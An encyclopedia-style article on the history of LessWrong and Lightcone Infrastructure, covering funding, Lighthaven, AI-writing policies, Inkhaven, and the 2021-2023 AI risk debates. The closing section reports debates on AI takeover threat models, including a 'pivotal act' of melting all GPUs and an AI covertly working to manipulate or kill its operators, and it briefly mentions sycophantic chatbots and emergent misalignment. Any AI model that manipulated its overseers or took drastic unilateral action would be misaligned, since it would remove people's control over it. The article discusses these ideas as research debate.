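Before 2017, MIRI, Trike Apps and volunteers kept LessWrong running, and nobody worked on it full-time. On Manifund, Habryka wrote that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI stopped looking after the site around 2012, and that programming and moderation gradually declined until 2015. It is unclear how much running the site cost MIRI or Trike.

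The team that rebuilt the site started with $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped Habryka plan the software. The team spent the money on salaries and maintenance. CFAR's sponsorship made gifts from American donors tax-deductible.

Spending grew to an average of about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023, excluding construction at Lighthaven. In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that he had added about one person a year to the core team, which by then had seven members. He looks for people who can do almost any job in the organisation, so that he can move them when priorities change.

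The organisation's priorities changed. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on Lightcone, the new name was announced on 1 October 2021, and the mission is to build infrastructure for people who are helping humanity's long-term future, which is much broader than running a forum.

Moderating LessWrong has taken up more and more of the staff's time. During 2025 the amount of new writing more than tripled, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text. According to Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, new moderation tools cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40 per cent.

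### A hotel in Berkeley

By 2021, LessWrong users were increasingly telling the team that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback, which new website features could do little to provide. The team rented offices in downtown Berkeley for a year or two, then bought the Rose Garden Inn, a hotel, for $16.5 million and turned it into Lighthaven. The people who had built the forum managed the renovation, which cost about $6 million. Habryka put the total for the renovation and a neighbouring property, which Lightcone bought for $1.2 million, at $7 million to $8 million.

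Tallinn lent $20 million, which covered the purchase price and $3.5 million of the renovation. Most of the rest came from SFF and Open Philanthropy. Lightcone pays 5 per cent interest, or $1 million a year, which does not reduce the debt.

Habryka originally expected Lighthaven to lose about $1 million a year. He started the project when donors had plenty of money for this kind of work, partly because of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders gave heavily to effective altruist causes. FTX never directly funded Lighthaven, but it encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Habryka later judged that the campus would have been worth building even without FTX, but that nobody would have risked funding it.

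### The loss of two large funders

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, had been one of Lightcone's three largest funders, along with Open Philanthropy and SFF. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was collecting money for the exchange's creditors, sued to recover what Lightcone had received. Court documents list at least six payments to CFAR between March and October 2022.

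Lightcone settled and, according to its 2024 fundraising appeal, returned about half of the Future Fund's money and spent another 15 per cent on lawyers, leaving about 35 per cent for the work the grants were meant to support. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy in 2023.

Open Philanthropy was the next funder to leave, though in 2023 it was still supporting the forum. According to its description of the grants, $2.59 million of the $2.96 million it recommended that year was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was the exit grant for Lightcone's other work.

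After those grants, Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants that might damage Moskovitz's reputation. It could not use Good Ventures' money for organisations that did almost any "rationality community building", even as a small part of their work.

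Habryka has repeatedly stressed that his former funders left for reasons other than doubts about whether Lightcone was a good use of money. Eli Rose, who worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, mostly supports this account. Rose thought it reasonable for donors who shared Lightcone's goals to consider it among their best options. But he said Good Ventures withdrew before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue funding Lightcone, and he was not sure what it would have decided.

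During 2023, Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million. Individual donors helped it survive. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, each gave $1 million. Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000.

### Tallinn's advance

Of the three large funders, only SFF was still giving, and Lightcone could not count on its full support. SFF asks a group of recommenders to assess applications, and about half of them usually have to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff.

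The FTX settlement further reduced Lightcone's funding. Tallinn and a company connected with SFF provided $1.7 million towards the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone, and to count the other half towards the advance, until he has withheld $1.29 million. SFF would have to recommend a total of $2.58 million before Lightcone could receive the full amount again.

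This explains the odd matching offer in the appeal for 2026. SFF added 12.5 per cent to other people's donations, up to $325,000 on gifts of $2.6 million. The original rate was 25 per cent, but half of the match went towards the advance. Habryka expected the advance to be nearly settled if the appeal met its target.

In 2024 he estimated very roughly that Lightcone could expect about one sixth of the funding it had in 2022, because two of the three large funders had gone and half of the third's money would go towards the advance.

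### The accounts for 2025

Lighthaven earns most of its keep from clients who rent it, while LessWrong has almost no income of its own. Lightcone Infrastructure's figures for 2025 show how much donors had to cover:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1 million in interest | $3.6 million |
| Lighthaven's income | $3.2 million |
| Lighthaven's shortfall | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
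| Interest for 2024, deferred to 2025 | $1.0 million |
| Total paid from donations | $3.1 million |

The late interest payment accounts for almost a third of the total. Lightcone had asked for $3 million in the previous winter's appeal so that it could pay the interest for both years, but it raised only a little over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, an effective altruist grantmaker, arrived in mid-2025, so Lightcone did not have to borrow against the neighbouring property.

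In the 2024 appeal, Habryka predicted that Lighthaven would break even in 2025, with costs and income of $2.6 million each. Its income was about $600,000 higher than that, but its costs were about $1 million higher, leaving a shortfall of about $400,000. The costs include roughly $300,000 in property tax, which Lightcone would get back if it wins an exemption it has applied for. That would reduce the shortfall to about $100,000.

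When Lighthaven opened to outside clients, the usual price was about $100 to $250 per person per day. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offered lower prices to projects that Lightcone thought were good for the world. Lightcone and organisations it already knew later agreed on prices halfway between the most the client said it would pay and Lightcone's estimate of the extra cost of hosting the event.

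On average, clients valued events at about twice the cost of hosting them. If an event costs Lightcone $50,000 and the client would pay up to $100,000, the price is $75,000, halfway between the two. The client gets a third more value than it pays for, and Habryka counts that surplus as part of Lighthaven's benefit to the world. The formula relies on clients being honest, since they pay less if they state a lower maximum.

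Lighthaven also earned more than a third of its 2025 income, about $1.2 million, from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that is moving to its own building. MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, so Habryka thinks its departure will eventually raise Lighthaven's income, although he did not expect to fill all the free dates in 2026.

### What LessWrong costs on its own

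The best breakdown of costs is in an undated budget, apparently from 2024, in Habryka's application on Manifund. It allocated $1.4 million to LessWrong and related online work, of which $1.3 million was for core staff and $100,000 for hosting and software. That was just over half of Lightcone's planned net spending of $2.7 million. Another $400,000 was for overheads and legal costs, some of which also supported the forum.

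It is hard to be more precise because the same people work on several projects. The $1.7 million for 2025 includes work on the websites for *AI 2027* and for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A team member wrote in the comments on the December 2025 appeal that often only one or two core staff are focused on LessWrong. The "LessWrong core staff" line probably pays partly for a team that can move to other work when Habryka thinks something else is more urgent.

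Advertising would cover little of the $1.4 million. Habryka estimated that LessWrong received about 20 million page views a year and that Google's advertising service would pay about $2 per thousand. That comes to $40,000 a year, which is about 3 per cent of the total and less than the cost of hosting. At the same rate, the site would need 700 million page views a year to pay for itself.

Habryka also estimated what LessWrong could earn from advertising at YouTube's rates. Readers spent about 12 million minutes a year on the site, so an advertisement every six minutes, at $15 per thousand, would bring in $30,000 a year, or perhaps $90,000 with sponsorship. If LessWrong earned as much per active user as Reddit, the total would be between $75,000 and $750,000, depending on who counts as active. Facebook's rates would give $600,000 to $6 million, but Facebook makes far more per user than most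 sites. One commenter on the 2025 appeal pointed out that a forum without advertisements also avoids the bad incentives they create.

### The appeal for 2026

On 13 December 2025, Habryka asked for $2 million to keep Lightcone's work going through 2026, and hoped to raise $3 million. Lightcone had less than a month's expenses in the bank. If it raised less than $1.4 million and could not get firm promises of more, he expected to close the organisation and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's archive, but did not think he would want to run the site long-term on a much smaller budget.

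Even $1.4 million would have required Lightcone to mortgage the neighbouring property. Habryka estimated that this would add $70,000 a year in interest and reduce Lighthaven's income by another $30,000 to $50,000.

As of June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on the donation site Every.org, showed $1,457,155 raised towards a goal of $2 million, which was $57,155 above the $1.4 million closure line. The final total is unclear because the page may not count bank transfers, shares and other gifts sent directly to Lightcone. Lightcone does not seem to have launched a new appeal by 5 December 2026, but the previous one did not appear until mid-December.

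Employees of AI companies could become a much larger source of money. In December 2025, Habryka thought Anthropic's staff might be trying to give away more than $5 billion a year by the end of 2026. But he did not want current employees of the leading AI companies to supply more than about 40 per cent of Lightcone's funding. He worried that they might all stop giving if Lightcone disagreed with them.

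A commenter replied that twenty independent-minded employees would be safer than a single foundation. Habryka agreed, but said he also regretted relying so much on Open Philanthropy. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent of their company's financial interests.

### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons is partly an attempt to prepare for this new money. It grew out of software that Lightcone helped build for SFF, which distributed more than $100 million in about five years. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* explains that donors can see all the applications and almost all the evaluators' assessments before they commit money. They can choose grants themselves or follow the evaluators they trust.

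When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $400,000 project, the first pays $300,000 and the second $100,000. This makes each donor less tempted to wait for someone else to pay. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have not applied.

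Donors pay a fee of 5 per cent of their grants, with 3 per cent going to Lightcone and 2 per cent to the evaluators. On the $400,000 project, Lightcone would receive $12,000 and the evaluators $8,000. If the platform handled $20 million a year, about the average for the earlier software, Lightcone would earn $600,000. The platform would need to handle about $47 million a year for Lightcone's share to cover the $1.4 million budget for LessWrong, not counting the platform's own costs.

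Other funds can use the platform to find projects. For example, Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* takes applications for a fund sponsored by the research nonprofit Ought and also enters them in the general round.

Lightcone's earlier grantmaking work had reduced the number of places where it could ask for money, because Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, a program Lightcone ran itself. Charging a fee avoids this problem, though it gives Lightcone a financial interest in how much donors give through its platform. A board member of Manifund, which also experiments with grantmaking, would have preferred new projects of this kind to go to Manifund, but acknowledged that he might be biased.

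### Objections to the salaries and the debt

One reader calculated that Lightcone was spending $1.4 million on salaries for six people, or about $230,000 each, and suggested halving their pay while the organisation was struggling to survive. Habryka's policy is to pay about 70 per cent of what he is confident his staff could earn in industry. In 2025 he wrote that salaries had fallen below that level because he had not raised them for some time. If $230,000 is 70 per cent, the industry salary would be about $330,000. Another commenter put total pay for senior technical staff at OpenAI at around $900,000.

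Halving salaries would save about $700,000 a year, slightly more than the $600,000 difference between what Lightcone needed to survive ($1.4 million) and what it wanted ($2 million). But staff would then earn about 35 per cent of what Habryka thinks they could get elsewhere, and his estimate is not independent.

The same reader also suggested charging Lighthaven's regular clients close to the most they would pay, since they would lose a good venue if Lightcone went bankrupt.

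CinnasVerses, a user on a forum hostile to the rationalist community, objected to the mortgage. They identified the lender as Slimrock, a company of Tallinn's, and pointed out that Slimrock would get a freshly renovated property if Lightcone could not pay. Tallinn might also be getting tax deductions for donating to a charity whose largest expense was repaying his loan.

Interest is a very large expense, but LessWrong's staff cost more in the budget on Manifund. It is also unclear whether Tallinn would profit if Lightcone failed. Habryka thinks the property might be worth $20 million to someone who ran it as a conference venue, but that most buyers would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and pay perhaps $15 million, in which case Tallinn would lose $5 million. A more serious concern is how much Lightcone depends on Tallinn, who holds its mortgage and is also the main source of SFF's money.

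### Samin's case against donating

In *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025), Mikhail Samin argued that donors might not approve of how Lightcone used their money. He had donated to Lightcone and was attending a writing program at Lighthaven when he published the post.

He objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. According to Samin, Habryka had also said he would let AI companies use the campus to recruit researchers, perhaps at a higher price. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they had given to support a place devoted to improving humanity's future.

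Habryka replied that the higher price might be three or four times the usual cost, or more, and could pay for a large part of Lightcone's work for months. He thought that at a high enough price, the AI company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. But a company would presumably agree only if it expected the event to be worth the price. Donors who want to avoid helping AI companies at all have reason to object, even if Lightcone would use the money well.

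Samin's other main complaint was about trust. He had told Habryka about another group's plans, hoping the two would cooperate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. A week later Habryka answered, "Lol, no, that's not how telling me things works". Samin thought someone in Habryka's position should be able to hear such things without using them against others who share his goals.

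Habryka replied that many of Samin's claims were false. He had understood Samin's message as a request to promise never to use what he had heard against the other group's interests, which is much more than keeping a secret. He said he would have refused if Samin had asked beforehand, but that he had treated the information as sensitive and did not think he had done anything with it that Samin would dislike.

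Because Habryka has administrator access to LessWrong, the dispute raised the question of whether staff read users' private messages and drafts. He said the staff never read private messages unless someone in the conversation reports them as spam, and never read established users' unpublished drafts. He acknowledged, however, that no special technical safeguards stopped staff from seeing messages. Samin later added that Lightcone had banned him from Lighthaven and put his name on a list it shares with event organisers.

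Samin also thought that keeping LessWrong running should not cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars, especially if volunteers and programmers in cheaper countries helped. Habryka put the minimum at $300,000 a year. He argued that even if one skilled person did the job for free, that person would give up at least $200,000 in income.

### Whether more money would help

Others thought highly of LessWrong but were less sure how much further donations would improve it. Rose, who considered Lightcone a reasonable choice for donors, found it plausible that the benefit of each extra dollar falls quickly, because users write most of the site's content. He guessed it might fall three to ten times as steeply as at many other organisations he had assessed, but called this a "very made-up number".

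One reader worried that new features were cluttering the pages and wanted to donate separately to the site and to Lighthaven, the venue. After Habryka replied with more details, the reader compared the current design with older versions and became more optimistic. Another reader would happily have recommended donating to Lighthaven alone, but thought LessWrong might simply be drawing writers away from their own blogs, where they would have had more influence.

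A donor who had given $100,000 the previous year gave nothing in the 2025 appeal. The donor thought LessWrong was great but was unenthusiastic about much of Lightcone's newer work, such as its campaigns to influence public opinion. Ideally, the donor would have one or two people keep the site going, mostly in maintenance mode, while the rest of the team went off to do research or build something new.

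Habryka's minimum of $300,000 suggests that LessWrong could be much smaller. But he has said he would not want to run it that way for long, so anyone who wants the cheaper version would probably have to find someone else to run it.

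## How artificial intelligence became the main subject

Yudkowsky started LessWrong partly to get people thinking about AI, but banned the subject for the site's first two months. He announced the ban in *And say no more of it* on 9 February 2009, shortly before the site opened. The ban covered "Friendly AI", his term for AI that is safe and beneficial, and the singularity, the idea that self-improving machines could rapidly overtake human intelligence. It expired at the end of April, according to LessWrong's wiki page *Topic that must not be named*. Users called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and sometimes gave the Singularity Institute a similar name.

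The current version of Yudkowsky's 2009 introduction to the site doesn't mention the ban. The original version probably did, because an old index, LessWrong's *2009 Articles*, lists the introduction under "Topic that must not be named".

### Why Yudkowsky banned it

Yudkowsky thought he had written too much about AI on Overcoming Bias and apologised to readers who weren't interested. He wanted LessWrong to reach a more general audience. He also thought that AI, like quantum mechanics and consciousness, tended to "drive people crazy", even when there was truth behind it.

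Another concern was motivation. Yudkowsky had found that people lost interest in the work that had to come before building a safe AI, because it seemed dull by comparison. Someone handing out leaflets about clear thinking might therefore become less enthusiastic if the leaflets were also a first step towards safe AI, even though this gave the work an additional benefit.

He was open about his longer-term plan to "produce rationalists" first and then recruit some of them. He thought this would work only if the site valued rationality for its own sake. In his view, members could sometimes discuss AI as one of several causes, but anything more would "poison the community".

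One reader objected that nobody can fully serve two goals at once. Another had come for the AI posts and begged for their return. Later commenters disagreed about the site's ties to the Singularity Institute. One wanted LessWrong to separate from the institute, while another suggested inviting other causes to recruit on the site too.

### The rise in AI posts

In 2021, AI was still one subject among several on LessWrong. Posts have topic tags, and none of the six most common (Rationality, AI, World Modeling, World Optimization, Community and Practical) covered more than 30 per cent of posts that year. Around April 2022 the number of AI posts began to rise steeply, while the numbers for most other tags stayed about the same. A member of the site's staff reported in *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022) that by that autumn the frontpage was often almost entirely about AI.

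Nobody seems to have published AI's share of posts for every year from 2017 to 2026, so it is hard to say how much further the change has gone. Tags are also an imprecise measure, because a post can have several and some posts discuss AI without having the tag. An essay on how to reason about AI, for example, may count under both AI and Rationality. The staff's count included every post with at least zero karma, and AI's share was higher among posts with more karma.

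Other subjects could lose space on the frontpage even if people wrote about them as much as before. In a hypothetical month, 30 of 100 posts are about AI. If the number of AI posts triples to 90 and the number of other posts stays at 70, AI's share rises from 30 to 56 per cent.

### What caused it

The AI Alignment Forum helped prepare for the change. Its posts had appeared on LessWrong since 2018, and it was meant to let people learn about alignment without personally knowing one of the field's few researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that learning the subject from public material in 2017 was either impossible or took more than 200 hours, but that by 2020 many people could get started in 20 to 30. However, AI still made up no more than 30 per cent of posts three years after the forum opened, so the forum alone can't explain the sudden rise.

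In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky published two very pessimistic posts about humanity's chances of surviving AI. The same season, Google announced the large language model PaLM, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The staff member who reported the rise thought these events had convinced many readers that the danger was real, and that these readers were writing posts as they worked out what to think.

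Training programmes such as SERI MATS, now called MATS, were also producing new full-time AI safety researchers, some of whom had good reasons to post on LessWrong as part of their work. One former philosophy student, whose comment Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted, said that an academic paper on the same subjects took ten times as long to write as a LessWrong post. The student added that papers took years to publish and years more to draw replies from strangers, while LessWrong posts got comments quickly.

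The number of AI posts began to rise about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the chatbot could not have started the trend, but it brought many more people to the site. Some of the causes lay outside LessWrong. *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023* (2024) found that AI safety had also become the biggest subject on the EA Forum. Overall engagement there fell in 2023, so more discussion of AI did not always make a forum busier.

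LessWrong users continued to discuss AI research and policy. In 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, they discussed when very powerful AI might arrive, laws such as the EU's AI Act, and emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly at one narrow task makes it behave badly more generally.

Good writing on rationality was also harder to find. The staff member wanted it from people who had thought seriously and achieved something as a result, but in the LessWrong community those people were increasingly working on AI. The Sequences addressed mistakes that were common twenty years earlier, and some of their ideas, such as thinking in probabilities, had since become more widely known. The staff member hoped someone would write a more up-to-date foundation, but didn't want to fill the site with mediocre rationality essays to balance the posts on AI.

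### Filters and reading lists

The staff weren't sure the change was bad, because if AI was the most important problem in the world, it might be good for many people to work on it. One of their two main worries was that people with other things to contribute might see only AI and leave. The other was that AI raises philosophical and political questions that people easily get confused about. The staff thought the site's main advantage in dealing with these questions was its culture of careful reasoning.

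Some users asked why the staff didn't move all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The staff replied that the Alignment Forum was meant for a selection of especially good work, and that most discussion of that work was supposed to happen on LessWrong. They also said that moving the posts wouldn't change what people were thinking about.

Instead, the staff tried to make older and more varied writing easier to find. They asked Duncan Sabien to turn CFAR's handbook into a series of posts, which they called an "emergency injection of rationality". They also made a selection of the Sequences that a newcomer could read in a weekend and added a rotating frontpage display of other good series. They limited archive recommendations to posts on rationality and world modeling, and in January 2023 they began promoting posts on those two subjects in the default list of new posts.

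Readers could already change how much of each subject they saw, but the controls were hard to find. One longtime user, who came to the site almost entirely for AI, suggested letting people raise or lower the ranking of each tag. A staff member explained that the site already had this feature, and the user confirmed that it was exactly what they wanted.

The controls worked by adding or subtracting karma when the site ranked posts for that reader. A fixed bonus of 10 points triples a score of 5 but raises a score of 100 by only a tenth. The staff considered multipliers, which would raise both scores by the same proportion. But one user pointed out that multipliers would push posts with negative karma even lower, so a reader might never see a post at −1 that covered all of their favourite subjects.

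The filters didn't work for everyone. One reader without a technical background, who had been visiting regularly since the relaunch, found discussion of AI severely distressing and had hidden the AI tag, but untagged posts and passing references still got through. The reader had considered blocking the whole site.

Another reader had the opposite problem, with too much to read about AI and no easy way to choose. Many posts didn't cite earlier work, so it was unclear which had new ideas and which unknowingly repeated old ones. The reader now skipped almost all of them and visited less often. The reader thought that requiring authors to explain what they were building on would lead to fewer and better posts.

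Filters also don't affect the quality of what people submit, so the staff relied on reviewing newcomers' first posts and comments to maintain it.

### Traffic from 2022 to 2026

Traffic and activity rose sharply in 2023. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure attributed this to ChatGPT, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, and one of his pessimistic posts from 2022. By late 2024 the spike was over, but most measures of activity were still four to five times as high as in 2017 and about twice the old site's peak.

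Only a small part of this audience wrote anything. According to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, about 40,000 logged-out visitors and 4,000 logged-in users came to the site in a typical week in autumn 2024, and about 400 of the logged-in users commented.

In 2025 the site had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, or about 60,000 a day, more than three times the old site's average between 2009 and early 2017. Lightcone Infrastructure reported almost twice as many users as in previous years and about 65 per cent more views.

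If views rose by 65 per cent to 22 million, there were about 13 million in 2024, but the estimate in that year's appeal was around 20 million views and 3 million users a year. That estimate may reflect the busier year of 2023, or Lightcone may have counted differently. Most visits are also to posts more than a year old, so the increase in views doesn't show how many people were reading the new posts about AI.

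Lightcone published the 2025 figures in its December appeal and does not seem to have released any for 2026 by 5 December.

### Posts written by AI

By 2025 AI had also become a source of writing on the site. Lightcone Infrastructure thought chatbots were recommending LessWrong as a good place to discuss AI and sending it hundreds or thousands of people a day. Chatbots also helped people write "huge mountains of slop", which the moderators had to sort through to avoid missing promising new writers. The amount of new writing more than tripled that year.

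The number of rejected posts jumped in March 2025, and the staff blamed a "super sycophantic" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A chatbot that flatters its users could plausibly convince them that a weak theory is a discovery, and then help them write it up. However, the dates don't match well, because OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the version it withdrew for excessive flattery came out in late April 2025. Rejections can also rise because moderators become stricter or better at recognising AI text.

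Under LessWrong's first policy on AI writing, people who used AI to help them write had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. They also had to check and understand everything they included, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In practice, the rule on style amounted to a ban. The moderators enforced it fairly consistently on newcomers, but very inconsistently on established users.

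In March 2026 LessWrong replaced this policy. Authors can now include AI text, but they have to put it in a block labelled with the model's name. The rule also covers AI text that a person edited and human text that an AI substantially rewrote. Light editing, code and help with research don't need a label. A program scans posts for unlabelled AI text and rejects those with a high score, even if the author is an established user. Even with labels, the staff are unlikely to approve a newcomer's post that consists largely of AI blocks, and they will probably tell established users to stop if such posts become a nuisance.

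The staff argued mainly that readers treat a post as testimony, a report of what its author thinks. If someone asks an author why they are confident about a claim, the author should be able to answer. An author who let an AI write the sentence may reread it and find that they aren't confident. Even an AI edit can add or remove qualifications without the author noticing.

Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the policy treated very different uses of AI alike. He often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini turn the recording into text that sounds like his earlier writing, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as AI text, and he expected readers to take the label as a reason to skip them. He suggested letting authors state that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written every word.

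Habryka did not trust authors to judge this, because even some users with high karma had misjudged it. But the staff said that Nanda's posts were fine and that cleaning up dictation was a different matter. All four posts he mentioned had scored zero on their detector. The written rule was therefore stricter than what the staff intended to enforce, and Nanda suggested rewording it.

Another moderator was more worried than Habryka that AI text would damage the site's culture, and wanted the blocks to look like quotations so that people skimming a post wouldn't mistake them for the author's words.

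In July, the EA Forum began labeling posts automatically according to their score on Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector (EA Forum, 2026). It had previously asked authors to disclose their use of AI, but some who had barely used it added unnecessary notices, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that were mostly AI-generated.

### Inkhaven

Inkhaven was a writing residency that Lightcone ran at Lighthaven in November 2025. The 41 writers paid Lightcone to attend, whereas in 2021 LessWrong's administrators had paid people to write book reviews. The writers had to publish a blog post every day or leave, and all 41 finished. In *5 things I learned after 10 days of Inkhaven*, an organiser described refusing every request to relax the rule to one post every two or three days.

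The residency had a large effect on LessWrong, even though most participants published on Substack instead. *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* reports that posts rose 57 per cent, from 477 to 749, and total words rose from 1 million to 1.46 million. It attributes the increase to 21 people involved in the residency and three others who copied the idea.

Lightcone Infrastructure compared the Inkhaven posts with the rest of that month's writing:

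| November 2025 | Inkhaven posts | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 212 | 536 |
| Average karma | 50 | 27.8 |
| Posts in the top 20 | 11 | 9 |

Lightcone concluded that Inkhaven posts were about twice as likely as other posts to reach the top 20. By its own figures, however, they were about three times as likely, at about 5.2 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent.

This is good evidence that a daily deadline doesn't have to produce bad posts. It is weaker evidence about variety, because karma doesn't show what a post is about and no one seems to have compared the subjects before and during the residency. The best evidence about variety is a comment that Lightcone reprinted. The commenter had found the frontpage increasingly "corporate", with too many posts written to please everyone, but thought that the posts in November covered a much broader range of subjects and that interesting discussions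 had moved from quick takes back to full posts.

Part of the improvement came from people already central to the site, with LessWrong's own team writing 21 per cent of the Inkhaven words. Posts by people outside the residency also received less attention, and their median karma fell from 16 to 13. One reader found the number of posts tiring and was "extremely glad" when it fell again. Another had considered unsubscribing from several participants because of the quality of their posts, but approved of practising so intensively and hoped their writing would improve.

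Lightcone ran a second residency in April 2026. *Going Back* (2026), by a writer from the first group who visited in the third week, describes the new participants as louder, "a bit less rationalist" and more inclined to publish close to the deadline. The writer enjoyed it but found too many of the posts were about Inkhaven itself. The residency nearly covered its costs in 2025, so Lightcone may be able to keep running it, but there is little evidence so far that it changes what people write about on LessWrong during the rest of the year.

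### Success or loss

Yudkowsky planned to teach people to reason well and then recruit some of them to work on AI. LessWrong now has many readers and writers who do that work, so the rise of AI on the site is partly what he wanted. It is a failure by his other standard, since he wanted AI to be one cause among several and warned that the subject could take over the site.

It is hard to say which view most users hold, since people who dislike the change are more likely to have left and many newcomers came because of it. The former philosophy student, who first learned about AI risk on the old site, still valued LessWrong highly and had just donated to it. But he expected it to matter less in future, because AI had become so popular that people had many other places to discuss it.

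The longtime user who came to LessWrong for AI preferred it to Reddit partly because its thoughtful writers often disagreed with him. He thought the Sequences were "tragically flawed" because they relied on assumptions about the brain and AI that had not held up now that AI systems learn from large amounts of data. But he also credited them with teaching people to change their minds when the evidence changes.

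## The AI risk debates of 2021 to 2023

Between September 2021 and March 2023, as AI became LessWrong's main subject, some of its best-known writers argued about how likely AI was to kill everyone and what people could do about it. They mainly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can, and far more capable systems. Most took the danger seriously, but they disagreed about how hard alignment would be, how much warning people would get, and whether anyone could slow the technology down.

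### Whether a capable AI has to pursue goals

In September 2021 MIRI set up private channels on the chat service Discord for Yudkowsky to argue with researchers less pessimistic than he was. Nate Soares moderated, and MIRI later published the logs. In the opening conversation, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed whether an AI could be brilliant at research without trying to change the world.

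Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. He thought somebody had to use that time to carry out a "pivotal act", a step that would stop everyone else from building an AGI that would destroy the world. His standard example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He said he didn't plan to do this and had a safer act in mind, which he didn't describe.

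Ngo proposed using AI to do alignment research faster than people can. He thought an AI could understand the world much better than people while being less "agentic", or less inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Humans seek power partly because their ancestors had to survive and compete with one another. Genes also pass on very little of what parents know, so evolution favoured people who could learn almost anything from scratch. Developers train neural networks under different conditions. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, could already do some reasoning, but it soon lost track of what it was doing.

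Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems requires searching for actions that lead to a desired result, and that an AI good at this search in one area will be close to being good at it in others. He compared it to a system that learns to drive red cars and could easily drive a blue one without being trained on it. He thought GPT-3 lacked goals because it had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, and he suspected that making such models bigger would not be enough to produce AGI.

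The two came closest to agreement on mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous, since a computer can check the proofs and the AI does not need to think about the real world. If one such proof could save the world, he would immediately make that his main line of research. Science worried him more because people have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form theories about the real world, and it may have to design experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences.

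Ngo then suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations and writes down its plans for people to read. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but that the same program would produce dangerous plans if someone described the real world to it as a hypothetical situation. Ngo asked whether training could make an AI spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that an AI designing nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time working out how to kill its operators.

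This is a good argument against the idea that a planner is safe because it only gives advice. It doesn't settle how capable an AI can become before the danger appears, the question Ngo most wanted answered. Yudkowsky thought the answer depended on a way of seeing intelligence that he had never managed to teach by explanation. He believed people needed "homework exercises" to learn it, but he hadn't worked out which ones to give. Ngo set out his own case in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, starting from the observation that AI had beaten people at tasks such as chess with far less general intelligence than experts had expected.

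In a later log on the EA Forum, Ngo argued that Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before, by relying too heavily on the idea that AI would rapidly improve itself. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this, saying that AI had become much more capable without improving itself and that he might have missed this because he was too busy arguing with Hanson.

The chat format let Ngo and Yudkowsky correct misunderstandings quickly. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both positions in a shared document and Yudkowsky commented on the wording. When Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this made failure sound inevitable. He accepted the sentence after Ngo added "on our current trajectory". But the logs were long and wandering. Yudkowsky admitted that he seemed to be avoiding Ngo's questions, because he had come with his own points to make. He also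 asked readers not to call any one argument his main one, since he chose his arguments to suit the person he was talking to.

In the comments, one reader asked why an AI should find good values harder to learn than competence, when both values and reality are complicated. Another replied that almost any demanding long-term task rewards competence, but very few reward exactly the values people want. The first reader then noted that people also tend to abandon society's values when they gain a lot of power, and moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

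### Sudden or gradual progress

Yudkowsky's other main opponent was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at the 3 per cent typical of recent decades it takes about 23 years. If Christiano is right, AI will transform the economy before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and people will have several years of obvious warning.

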